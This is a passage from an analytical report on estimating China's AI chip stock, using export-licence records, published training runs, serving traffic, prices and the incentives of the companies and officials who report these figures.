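Outside analysts will depend on leaks, court cases and Congress, which could publish the licence records as it did for the H200. Records of customer checks are less likely to become public. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep these records, and to treat a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a warning sign.

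Even complete licence records would miss small rentals. The rule counts data centres as one if they share workloads or replicate data, and otherwise counts them separately. A hundred unconnected sites could each rent 700 H100e to Chinese customers, 70,000 H100e in total, without any of them crossing the threshold. The rule may therefore push rented compute into smaller sites, where satellite images are least useful.

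Malaysia may become a better source. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the government published even national totals, analysts could compare the chips that entered Malaysia with those its data centres reported. They would still need the customers' names to work out how much of that compute China was renting.

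## Inferring compute from models, prices and serving capacity

When developers release a model, they often publish enough for outsiders to work out how much computation its training took. That total includes computation done on any chips, however the developer obtained them, whether rented, smuggled or domestic. But it covers only one training run, and the developer may have many times more chips than that run used.

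### Two ways to calculate training compute

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and tokens are the pieces of words it reads and writes. The usual rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each training token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make its prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust that parameter. Only active parameters are counted because most leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, so using the total would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

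The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to combine the two methods. It reports 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million H800-hours (one H800 running for an hour) on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The H800 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, whose 16-bit peak is around 990 trillion operations a second, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

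| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip time | 2.788 million hours × 3,600 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds |
| Speed per chip | compute ÷ chip time | 327 trillion operations a second |
| Utilisation | 327 ÷ 990 | 33% |
| Length of the run | 2.788 million hours ÷ 2,048 chips | 57 days |

A utilisation of 33% is believable for a large run. It rises to 35% without the 124,000 hours that DeepSeek spent after pre-training, the main stage in which the model reads the 14.8 trillion tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours from its own formulas, 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported.

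Choosing the wrong peak speed can cause a twofold error. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high, so the same run reached only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. An analyst who knows only the chip-hours has to guess the utilisation, which could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50% of the 16-bit peak. For DeepSeek-V3, that range gives 2.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

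Both sets of figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that its account is consistent. If DeepSeek had understated the tokens and the hours by the same proportion, the check would not reveal it. The check would catch a large understatement of the hours alone. For example, a claim of 900,000 hours would have required the chips to run at slightly more than their full 16-bit speed.

### Why one run says little about the fleet

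DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the 116,000 that ChinaTalk counts as lawful Chinese purchases. The company could have published the same V3 report whether it owned 3,000 chips or 50,000. DeepSeek notes that its stated cost of $5.576 million, which assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour, excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also excludes chips that were serving users or training other models at the time.

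A published training run gives a minimum for the compute a developer could use, but not for the compute it owned. The model contains no evidence of whether the developer rented the cluster or which country the cluster was in.

### What the models of 2026 disclose

Several leading Chinese developers still publish the parameter and token counts that the rule uses. The counts below come from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) and the model page of the electronics company Xiaomi. The last column shows how many H800s would finish each run in 90 days at DeepSeek-V3's efficiency.

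| Model | Active parameters, billions | Training tokens, trillions | Compute, 10²⁴ FLOP | H800s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 | 1,300 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 1,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 | 32 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 | 3,800 |
| GLM-5 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 | 2,700 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 42 | 27 | 6.8 | 2,700 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 | 15.5 to 33 (assumed) | 9.7 to 20.6 | 3,800 to 8,100 |

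None of these runs needed an influx. Even the highest figure for Kimi K3 is 7% of the H800s that Chinese companies bought lawfully in 2023. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times the compute of V3, released roughly a year and a half earlier, and the world's AI compute grew faster than that over the same period. These models are equally compatible with a Chinese stock of one million H100e and one of four million.

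Moonshot disclosed the least about Kimi K3. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters but not the number of active parameters or training tokens. Outsiders learned the number of active parameters ten days later, when Moonshot released the weights (the file of learned parameters). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the accompanying configuration file that each token uses 16 of 896 experts, or 104 billion parameters. Training therefore took about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens. The table assumes that Moonshot used at least as many tokens as for K2 and no more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

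On those assumptions, K3 took between 3.3 and 6.9 times the compute of K2, which was about a year older. That increase outpaced the growth in the world's compute, so Moonshot probably had more chips in 2026, trained for longer or gave one model a larger share of its cluster, but we can't determine which from the table.

Published weights let outsiders verify a model's parameter count but not the number of tokens it was trained on. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.2's published files contain 753 billion parameters, slightly more than the 744 billion that Zhipu advertises for the family. Inspecting the files would not show whether a developer trained on 28 trillion tokens or 40 trillion. A company that offers a model only over the internet doesn't reveal even the model's parameter count.

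### Compute spent after pre-training

The rule covers pre-training, but developers now make some of their largest improvements afterwards. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". The card doesn't report how much compute that stage used. If GLM-5.2 had no more pre-training than GLM-5, the rule gives the same estimate of 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all three models, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at programming.

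Xiaomi disclosed more about MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is the same size as its predecessor. According to TuttoAndroid's *Xiaomi apre a tutti MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the company spent $2.62 million on reinforcement learning and finished in under six days. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, that sum buys 1.31 million chip-hours. Using them in six days would take at least 9,100 chips, or 4,500 if Xiaomi calculated its spending at $4 an hour.

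DeepSeek reported only 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training in 2024, so Xiaomi used about 260 times as many. Xiaomi's run would have totaled 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if its chips had run as efficiently as DeepSeek's did in training. The true figure is probably lower, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which uses a chip's arithmetic units less fully than pre-training does.

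凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the team, called this probably the largest single reinforcement-learning run for any open model and said the team put all its computing power into it. If that is literally true, the estimate of 4,500 to 9,100 chips is close to the team's whole supply, which can rarely be learned from a training run. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) describes how Xiaomi also showed the run live before releasing the model. Other developers are unlikely to do this regularly.

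For the other two developers, the missing part is hard to estimate. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist version of V4 for each field, such as mathematics and programming, and then taught one model to imitate them all. Moonshot trained nine such specialists for K3 and created 51.2 million temporary virtual computers for training and testing, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Converting either number into a chip count would require knowing how long each task ran.

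Technical notes sometimes reveal which chips a developer has. Moonshot tested K3 on one benchmark with H20s instead of the H100s that the official version requires, and adapted the GPU tasks in another benchmark to the H20. It evidently had H20s available for testing in mid-2026. Their use in testing is weak evidence about which chips Moonshot trained on, because a company short of fast chips would keep them for training and run its tests on slower ones.

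### Working back from tokens served

A developer also needs chips to answer users, and the number depends on how much they use the model:

serving chips = tokens served per day ÷ tokens one chip can serve per day

The best worked example is still DeepSeek's disclosure of early March 2025, which covered 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models through its website, app and paid API. On average, DeepSeek used about 227 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips. The chips processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, so each handled about 428 million tokens a day, or 17.8 million an hour.

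More than half of the incoming tokens, 342 billion, needed almost no new computation because DeepSeek had stored the results from earlier requests. Without those tokens, each chip processed about 10 million tokens an hour. The stored share has since grown for some uses. Moonshot reports that it exceeds 90% when people use Kimi for programming, because the program repeatedly sends the same files to the model. A company's token count can therefore increase severalfold with little extra computation.

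China's National Data Administration said the country was using more than 30 trillion tokens a day by the end of June 2025. At DeepSeek's rate of 428 million tokens a day per chip, that would take about 70,000 H800s. ChinaTalk estimates that token use worldwide grows roughly fivefold a year. If China kept pace, its use would have reached 150 trillion tokens a day by mid-2026, enough to occupy 350,000 H800s, or an eighth of its estimated stock. But DeepSeek is unusually efficient at serving models. If the average Chinese company got a fifth as many tokens from each chip, the same traffic would need 1.75 million H800s.

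The rate per chip also changes with each generation of models. With a million tokens in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 did, and a tenth of the memory for storing that context. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic. The savings are smaller for short conversations, but they are large enough to hide a change in the number of chips, so doubled traffic from a company that has just changed models is not evidence of new hardware.

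DeepSeek also moved chips from serving to research and training at night, when fewer people were online. Adding a company's serving chips to its training chips can therefore count the same hardware twice.

### Prices and shortages

Low prices don't show that a developer has plenty of chips. Xiaomi charges $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, low enough compared with most leading models to look subsidized. If its chips handle the same traffic as DeepSeek's did in 2025, a reasonable assumption for a model with 42 billion active parameters, each chip would earn about $64 a day from new input and $81 from output. Renting the chip at $2 an hour would cost $48 a day. Xiaomi could pay up to $6 an hour before losing money on the chips, so efficient serving could explain the price without a subsidy.

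High prices are just as ambiguous. Moonshot charges $3 for input and $15 for output on K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts these prices with that of DeepSeek's R1, which sold at a steep discount to American rivals. K3's output costs 17 times as much as MiMo's, although K3 activates only 2.5 times as many parameters. Moonshot may have set the price high to ration scarce chips, or because customers were willing to pay more for a better model.

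Speed is a little more informative, since an overloaded provider tends to make every user wait. In its notes on one test, Zhipu uses speeds of 40 tokens a second for K3 and 115 for GLM-5.3, based on measurements by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. But K3 is a much larger model, and providers can choose to serve more users at once at a lower speed.

Limits on new customers are better evidence of a shortage. According to genaiassembling, which doesn't give a source, Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked compute. Demand for a popular release can exceed even a growing supply of chips, so the pause doesn't show that Moonshot had fewer chips than before.

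Release delays need the same care. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to need safety tests first. A few months later, Zhipu reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. An outsider who saw only the two delays could easily have attributed both to the same cause.

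These signals would be most useful if several changed together. If Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba all lifted their limits and served their existing models faster and more cheaply within a few weeks, new chips would be a good explanation. Better software can produce the same changes at one company, but it is less likely to reach three rivals in the same month.

### ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate

Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk, estimates how many chips China needs by adding up the country's workloads, from chatbots to video generation and surveillance.

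| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips busy serving users at any moment | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for serving, if 55% are busy | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 128,000 |
| Minimum need | 558,000 |
| Total stock, after dividing by 20% | 2.8 million |

Four-fifths of the final figure comes from the last step, which assumes that 20% of the fleet is working at any moment. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible, which gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million. He bases these percentages on conversations and commonly quoted values. His central estimate almost matches the 2.7 million that his colleague Aqib Zakaria reached by counting supplies. They didn't compare numbers beforehand, but Corvino concedes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

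The last step also seems to count idle time twice. If 20% is the share of all chips that are operating, the number of operating chips should be divided by it. The 558,000 already includes serving chips that are idle 45% of the time and a training pool that Corvino assumes is active for only four months a year. His training budget of 298 million chip-hours would keep an average of 34,000 chips busy all year. Adding the 237,000 gives 271,000 operating chips, and dividing by 20% gives a stock of about 1.4 million, half the published 2.8 million. The published figure would be right only if about 10% of the fleet were operating, the bottom of Corvino's range.

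The figure of 558,000 isn't a firm minimum either. To convert business customers' tokens into chips, Corvino assumes that one H100e serves 0.8 million tokens an hour. DeepSeek's H800s served 22 times as many in 2025. At DeepSeek's rate, the 50,000 H100e that he allots to Chinese business customers would shrink to about 2,200. But his implied traffic also looks much too low. Even if all 237,000 chips served language models at his rate, they would produce only 4.6 trillion tokens a day, less than a sixth of the official figure for mid-2025. The low serving rate would make his estimate too high and the low traffic would make it too low, and we would need better data on both to know which error is larger.

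To estimate training compute, Corvino started from DeepSeek-V3's reported hours, raised them by half because he suspects that Chinese companies understate their compute, and scaled the result to about twenty developers of different sizes. At V3's efficiency, the five 2026 pre-training runs in the table above would take 30 to 40 million H800-hours in total, at most 13% of his annual estimate. Most of the rest would have to come from unpublished models, experiments and failed runs, for which there is very little evidence.

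The method is also limited as a way to detect an influx because it measures chip use. If 200,000 new chips sat in a warehouse, the result would not change until someone used them. The method also converts growth in use directly into growth in the estimated stock. In one of Corvino's scenarios, a fivefold rise in serving raises China's total to 11 million H100e by the end of 2026, more than half of the 20 million that Epoch AI then estimated for the entire world. Companies would almost certainly run their existing chips harder and use less compute per token long before they bought that many.

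### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence

*'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's index of test results in September 2026, the highest of any model with public weights and two points above xAI's Grok 4.6. It would be wrong to conclude from this that Xiaomi has more compute than xAI, which owns Colossus 2, but some commentary makes a similar inference whenever a Chinese model does well.

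Xiaomi's previous model, with the same number of parameters, had scored 26. Most of the 20-point gain seems to have come from a six-day run costing $2.62 million. Zhipu's improvement was even larger on some tests. Zhipu measured GLM-5.3, which has no new base model, at 28.3 on a difficult programming benchmark, up from 4.6 for GLM-5.2.

Better methods reduce the compute needed for pre-training too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to pre-train than V3, but in DeepSeek's internal tests its base model beats that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training recipe make each unit of compute about 2.5 times as productive as in K2. If so, an analyst who used K2 as a guide to infer K3's compute from its scores would overestimate it by a factor of about 2.5.

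Distillation, the training of one model on another's output, makes scores an even weaker guide to a developer's compute. DeepSeek had to pay for both models when it distilled its own R1 into V3, but a developer that trains on answers from a rival's model benefits from compute that the rival paid for, on chips that may be in the United States. A developer can also raise its model's scores by renting chips abroad, which adds no hardware to its home country.

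Scores can mislead when the test changes. Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 on version 4.1 of its index and 44 on version 4.3. Putting both scores in one series would show a 13-point drop, even though the model had not changed.

Published parameters, tokens and chip-hours are much better evidence of compute than benchmark scores. If scores rise while pre-training compute stays the same, as with GLM-5.3, the cause is probably better methods or more post-training. An influx would become plausible if, within a few months, several developers released models pre-trained with five or ten times the compute of their previous ones. Moonshot may have made such a jump with K3, but it is only one developer.

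## Who gains by understating or overstating compute

Much of the evidence on China's compute comes from companies and officials who benefit if outsiders believe the total is high or low. Many have reasons to encourage either belief, depending on the audience. For instance, a Chinese AI laboratory may want to impress the public by needing few chips, but also want job applicants to know it has plenty.

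### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and the 50,000 chips

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only the chip time for V3's final training run, mostly pre-training, as the company acknowledged in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that hundreds of experiments came before that run. Press coverage still treated the figure as the cost of building the model.

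Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, gave the rival number. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he told CNBC in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), adding that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of export controls. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously", and neither man offered evidence.

Days later, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, only some of them H100s. It counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, so most of the rest were presumably H20s. Dylan Patel had guessed a similar total before Wang's interview, and Wang may have repeated it with the wrong chip name.

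Counting each of the 30,000 H20s as 0.15 H100e, the whole fleet equals about 24,500 H100e, half of what Wang's claim implies. There is also less reason to suspect smuggling, because Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s and H20s lawfully. Only the 10,000 H100s would need another explanation.

Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times the V3 figure. The two sums are compatible because the V3 figure is the rent on 2,048 chips for 57 days, while the $1.6 billion is the purchase price of a whole fleet. At $28,000 for an H100 or H800 and $12,000 for an H20, the 50,000 chips would cost $920 million, or about $1.3 billion as complete servers. Networking and the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought in 2021 could account for the rest. But this shows only that the price fits the chip count, and SemiAnalysis,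 which sells its detailed data to subscribers, did not publish evidence for the count.

DeepSeek's own disclosures cover far fewer chips. It used 2,048 to train V3 and an average of 1,814 a day to serve users in early 2025, which adds up to fewer than 4,000 even if no chip did both jobs. But Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips. They also argue that DeepSeek left compute out of its paper on the R1 model to hide the size of its fleet. The omission is weak evidence, because companies leave out such figures for many reasons and could do so with a fleet of almost any size.

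Both sides of the export-control debate found the numbers useful. Critics cited the cheap training run as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters could blame smuggling if they believed Wang, or late enforcement if they didn't. Heim and Huang blamed late enforcement, arguing that real restrictions began only in October 2023 and that it was too early to call the controls ineffective.

### The leaked investor meeting

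A transcript of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and prospective investors circulated in July 2026. In the transcript, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek has 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips and is trying to catch up with the United States with a twentieth of the compute. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* dates the meeting to 20 May and notes that DeepSeek has confirmed neither the transcript nor the figures.

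| Claim about DeepSeek | Date | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster that trained V3, from DeepSeek | December 2024 | 2,048 |
| Fleet, from Wang | January 2025 | 50,000 |
| Fleet, from SemiAnalysis, if the remainder were H20s | January 2025 | 24,500 |
| Fleet, from the leaked transcript | May 2026 | 20,000 |

If the transcript is genuine, Liang had good reason to be accurate, because he thought he was speaking privately to people about to invest. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) reports that the round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang himself and 10 billion from Tencent. But a founder raising money for chips also has a reason to understate how many he has. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek內部交流會談話曝光 梁文鋒直指輝達「護城河正快速瓦解」* reports that Liang told the investors resources were the only gap with the United States. He had made much the same complaint while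 High-Flyer was still paying for everything. In a remark that IFP quotes, he said the problem was chip bans and had never been money. The complaint is more believable because he first made it when he wasn't asking anyone for money.

The 20,000 figure does not confirm the SemiAnalysis estimate, because the two are 16 months apart and Liang reportedly buys every chip he can find at a reasonable price, so the fleet should have grown. He also mentioned 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated to 4,000 of Nvidia's B series, or about 10,000 H100e. It is unclear whether the 20,000 includes them. Using "H-equivalent" also avoids the awkward question of whether DeepSeek owns any H100s. DeepSeek most likely has a few tens of thousands of H100e, but there is no public proof of how many of the chips were restricted.

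Such frankness may not last. DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

### Huawei and its customers

Huawei benefits when people believe that its chips train leading models. After DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's processors to train the model. Shares in SMIC, which makes them, rose 10% in Hong Kong. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found much weaker evidence for this claim. Huawei hadn't specified which stage of training used its chips, and nothing public establishes that they were used for pre-training, which takes the most computation.

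Liang's claim that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip has a similar weakness. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about three times the work of Huawei's Ascend 950DT in inference, but eight to ten times in training. Counting 16,000 Huawei chips as 4,000 Nvidia chips is therefore reasonable for inference, but overstates their training capacity by at least a factor of two. A customer that depends on Huawei for scarce chips also has little reason to criticise them.

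Other Chinese companies gain politically from training on domestic hardware. Meituan, best known for food delivery, announced that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The claim is more credible because Meituan also admitted that each accelerator had less memory than an H800 and that this was the main bottleneck, which a company inventing a success would be unlikely to volunteer. The memory limit also rules out Huawei's 910C and suggests that the chips were the older 910B or something similar.

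The size of the cluster is harder to check because Meituan doesn't disclose how long the run took. Cunningham estimates that it used about 1.7 million accelerator-days, which 50,000 chips could finish in around 33 days and 10,000 chips in 170 days.

### Provinces and the central government

Chinese officials who have to meet a computing target benefit from a high total, and they can reach the target by counting chips that hardly anyone uses. In 2024 China added at least a million AI chips, about 70% from Nvidia and 30% from Huawei, according to ChinaTalk. Many local governments and companies bought them expecting easy profits, and chips ended up in scattered data centres that were hard to use or had no nearby demand. Counting chips also overstates their computing power. If all the Nvidia chips were H20s and the Huawei chips averaged 0.56 H100e, the million chips would equal about 273,000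 H100e.

Official figures on AI use are just as hard to convert into chip counts. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk cites a government claim that China processes 140 trillion tokens a day and calculates that this would take 7.3 million H100e, based on the low serving rate in ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate. At the rate DeepSeek reported in 2025, about 330,000 H800s would be enough. China's official computing total has similar definition problems.

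Beijing has an incentive to keep quiet about its restricted chips, because boasting about them would help Washington find the suppliers and justify tighter controls. Chinese officials can therefore exaggerate the national compute total without disclosing how much of it comes from restricted chips, which is what an analyst looking for an influx most wants to know.

### Nvidia, Washington and the analysts

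Nvidia wants permission to sell in China, so it benefits if smuggling looks rare and Chinese chips look strong. Its statements have supported both impressions. After Wang's interview, Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully" compliant with export controls, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. IFP disagrees and argues that the V3 cluster probably broke a separate American rule on supercomputers, even though DeepSeek had bought the chips lawfully.

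Nvidia also said that it had no evidence of diversion, but whether it has such evidence depends on how hard it has looked. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that prosecutors in a Florida case told the court that a smuggling scheme had shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. By May 2026 Nvidia was taking credit for prosecutions of would-be smugglers and calling diversion "a recipe for failure", on the grounds that it doesn't service diverted systems. This is a much weaker claim than having no evidence of diversion, since chips can reach China and work there without Nvidia's support.

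Jensen Huang has said that China is "right behind us" in chips. Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI agree that Chinese hardware is improving but point out that the leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

Analysts who favour tighter controls have the opposite incentives. They benefit from large estimates of smuggling, which support the case for enforcement, and from low estimates of Chinese chips' performance, which suggest that controls work. They can also choose units that suit their argument. IFP described the pending order for 1.3 million H20s as more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster. That is true by number of chips, but by arithmetic speed the order came to 195,000 H100e, roughly the same as Colossus if its chips were H100s. IFP was mainly worried about inference, where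 its comparison is fair, but a reader thinking about training would overestimate the order's relative size about sixfold.

American officials also have mixed incentives. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which would double its workforce, and evidence of widespread smuggling helps justify the request. Officials who defend the existing controls would rather show that few chips get through. Gerut reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal transfers of chip technology to China. But $347 million of that appears to come from two cases involving manufacturing equipment and design software, so the total is a poor measure of AI chip smuggling. Independent experts can have a stake as well. One expert Gerut quotes on the scale of the problem runs a company that monitors the grey market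 in chips.

### Weighing a self-interested statement

A self-serving statement can still be good evidence. Its value depends on what the speaker would lose by being caught in a lie, whether the statement damages the speaker's own position, and whether it can be checked against a record the speaker doesn't control. When Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that very few licensed H200s had shipped, he was defending his own agency's policy. But his claim could be checked against Nvidia's next accounts, which did not contradict it.

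Private messages often pass the second test. In one case Gerut describes, an alleged smuggler told his partner to delete every mention of China from a sales pitch. He had no reason to expect prosecutors to read the message, and it damages his defence. But it is better evidence of intent than of deliveries, because a company's compliance checks stopped the group's $170 million order for 750 servers.

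Applied to the main kinds of source, these tests give the following order, from most to least reliable.

| Kind of statement | Likely cost of lying | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | fines, lawsuits, prosecution | auditors, other companies' accounts |
| Licence records | lost licences, prosecution | export statistics, sellers' revenue |
| Technical reports | damaged reputation | released weights, consistency of the figures |
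| Official speeches | usually little | rarely any |
| Anonymous claims | little for the speaker | whatever the reporter can confirm |

Each kind of statement should be ranked for reliability only on the question it directly answers. Audited accounts answer questions about money, and licence records answer questions about what was permitted. Auditors check Nvidia's quarterly reports less thoroughly than its annual ones, but the company is legally liable for both. Guilty pleas rank near the top because defendants accept punishment for what they admit. A leaked transcript starts at the bottom and moves up as other records confirm its details.

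### ChinaTalk's correction for underreporting

In his demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino raised V3's reported chip-hours by 50%, to about 4.2 million, because he thinks Chinese laboratories have strong incentives to underreport. In his view, low figures make them look efficient and attract less attention from export-control officials.

The incentive is real, but we can't infer the size of the correction from it, and Corvino offers no measurement of that size. If DeepSeek reported V3's parameters and tokens correctly, 4.2 million hours would mean that its chips reached only 22% of their 16-bit peak speed instead of 33%. That is possible but rather poor for a company that designed its software to save chip time. DeepSeek could also have understated the tokens by the same proportion, with a true figure of about 22 trillion instead of 14.8 trillion. No public evidence rules this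 out. The correction can't represent the experiments that DeepSeek excluded, because Corvino adds those separately.

Fortunately the correction has little effect on his result.

| Multiplier on reported training | Training chips, H100e | Minimum need, H100e | Total stock, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,000 | 516,000 | 2.6 million |
| 1.5 (ChinaTalk) | 128,000 | 558,000 | 2.8 million |
| 3 | 256,000 | 687,000 | 3.4 million |

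These figures assume his whole training budget scales with the V3 figure, and the differences are smaller if some of it doesn't. Removing the correction lowers the total by about 8%, the same as assuming 21.6% of the fleet is working at any moment instead of 20%. A laboratory that wanted to hide its chips would also have little need to falsify the hours of one run, since it could publish them truthfully and not disclose the rest of its fleet.

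### What a watched state might publish

A state that expects outsiders to count its chips could ask developers not to publish chip models, cluster sizes or training hours. This is safer than publishing false figures, which outsiders could expose. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because companies can have commercial reasons for them. That could be why Meituan calls its processors "domestic" without naming the maker, and why Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used to train Kimi K3.

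Beijing could also encourage publicity for models trained on Huawei chips and discourage it for models trained on other chips. Analysts would then overestimate Huawei's share of the country's compute and underestimate Nvidia's. Exaggerating domestic production might be the most useful deception, because it would make American controls look pointless and provide an innocent explanation for compute that came from smuggled chips.

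That story would have limits. A state that smuggled in 250,000 H100e and credited the resulting models to Huawei chips would have to claim it had used about 325,000 Ascend 910Cs, half of the 650,000 that ChinaTalk estimates China has acquired. Analysts could compare that claim with estimates of Huawei's memory supply and with other customers' statements that they have its chips.

Secrecy would also hurt the people asked to keep it. Developers publish technical details to attract staff and customers, and local officials want credit for their data centres, so some would probably keep talking. Analysts would notice a move to secrecy sooner if they kept a list of what each company normally discloses. If several developers stopped reporting their chip-hours within a few months of each other, analysts would have reason to look more closely at foreign records, which Beijing can't edit.

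## How well published estimates of China's compute have held up

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 20%. Nobody has published a full count to check them against, but we can compare the estimates with each other, with the totals that Chinese agencies announce, and with evidence that came out later.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate of China's share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. The highest, about 20% in June 2025, comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. It counted 782 exaFLOPS in China out of 3,846 worldwide, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026). An H100 peaks at about 0.99 petaFLOPS (0.00099 exaFLOPS) at 16-bit precision, so 782 exaFLOPS at that precision would be about 790,000 H100e.

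Two other totals come up often. China's National Data Administration announced 1.59 million petaFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) for the end of 2025. The market-research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur project 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025.

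The last column of the table converts Epoch AI's shares using a world total of 20 million H100e, on the assumption that all the Chinese figures are 16-bit.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Central value | Range | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | end of 2025 | lawful imports and Huawei chips | just over 5% of world | none given | just over 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, smuggling report | end of 2025 | China's total, including smuggled chips | about three times 660,000 H100e | none given for the total | 2.0 |
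| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 onwards, published October 2026 | chips that ended up in China, including domestic ones | about 10% of world | none given | 2.0, if the data end in 2025 |
| ChinaTalk, supply | early 2026 | all four routes, including rented chips | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.8 |
| ChinaTalk, demand | early 2026 | chips needed for China's workloads | 2.8 million H100e | 1.9 to 5.6 million | 2.8 |
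| National Data Administration | end of 2025 | "intelligent computing" in China | 1.59 million petaFLOPS | none given | 1.6 |
| IDC and Inspur | 2025 | the same, by their own definition | 1,371 EFLOPS | none given | 1.4 |
| CAICT | June 2025 | AI computing equipment in China | 782 EFLOPS | none given | 0.8 |

### Matching the boundaries

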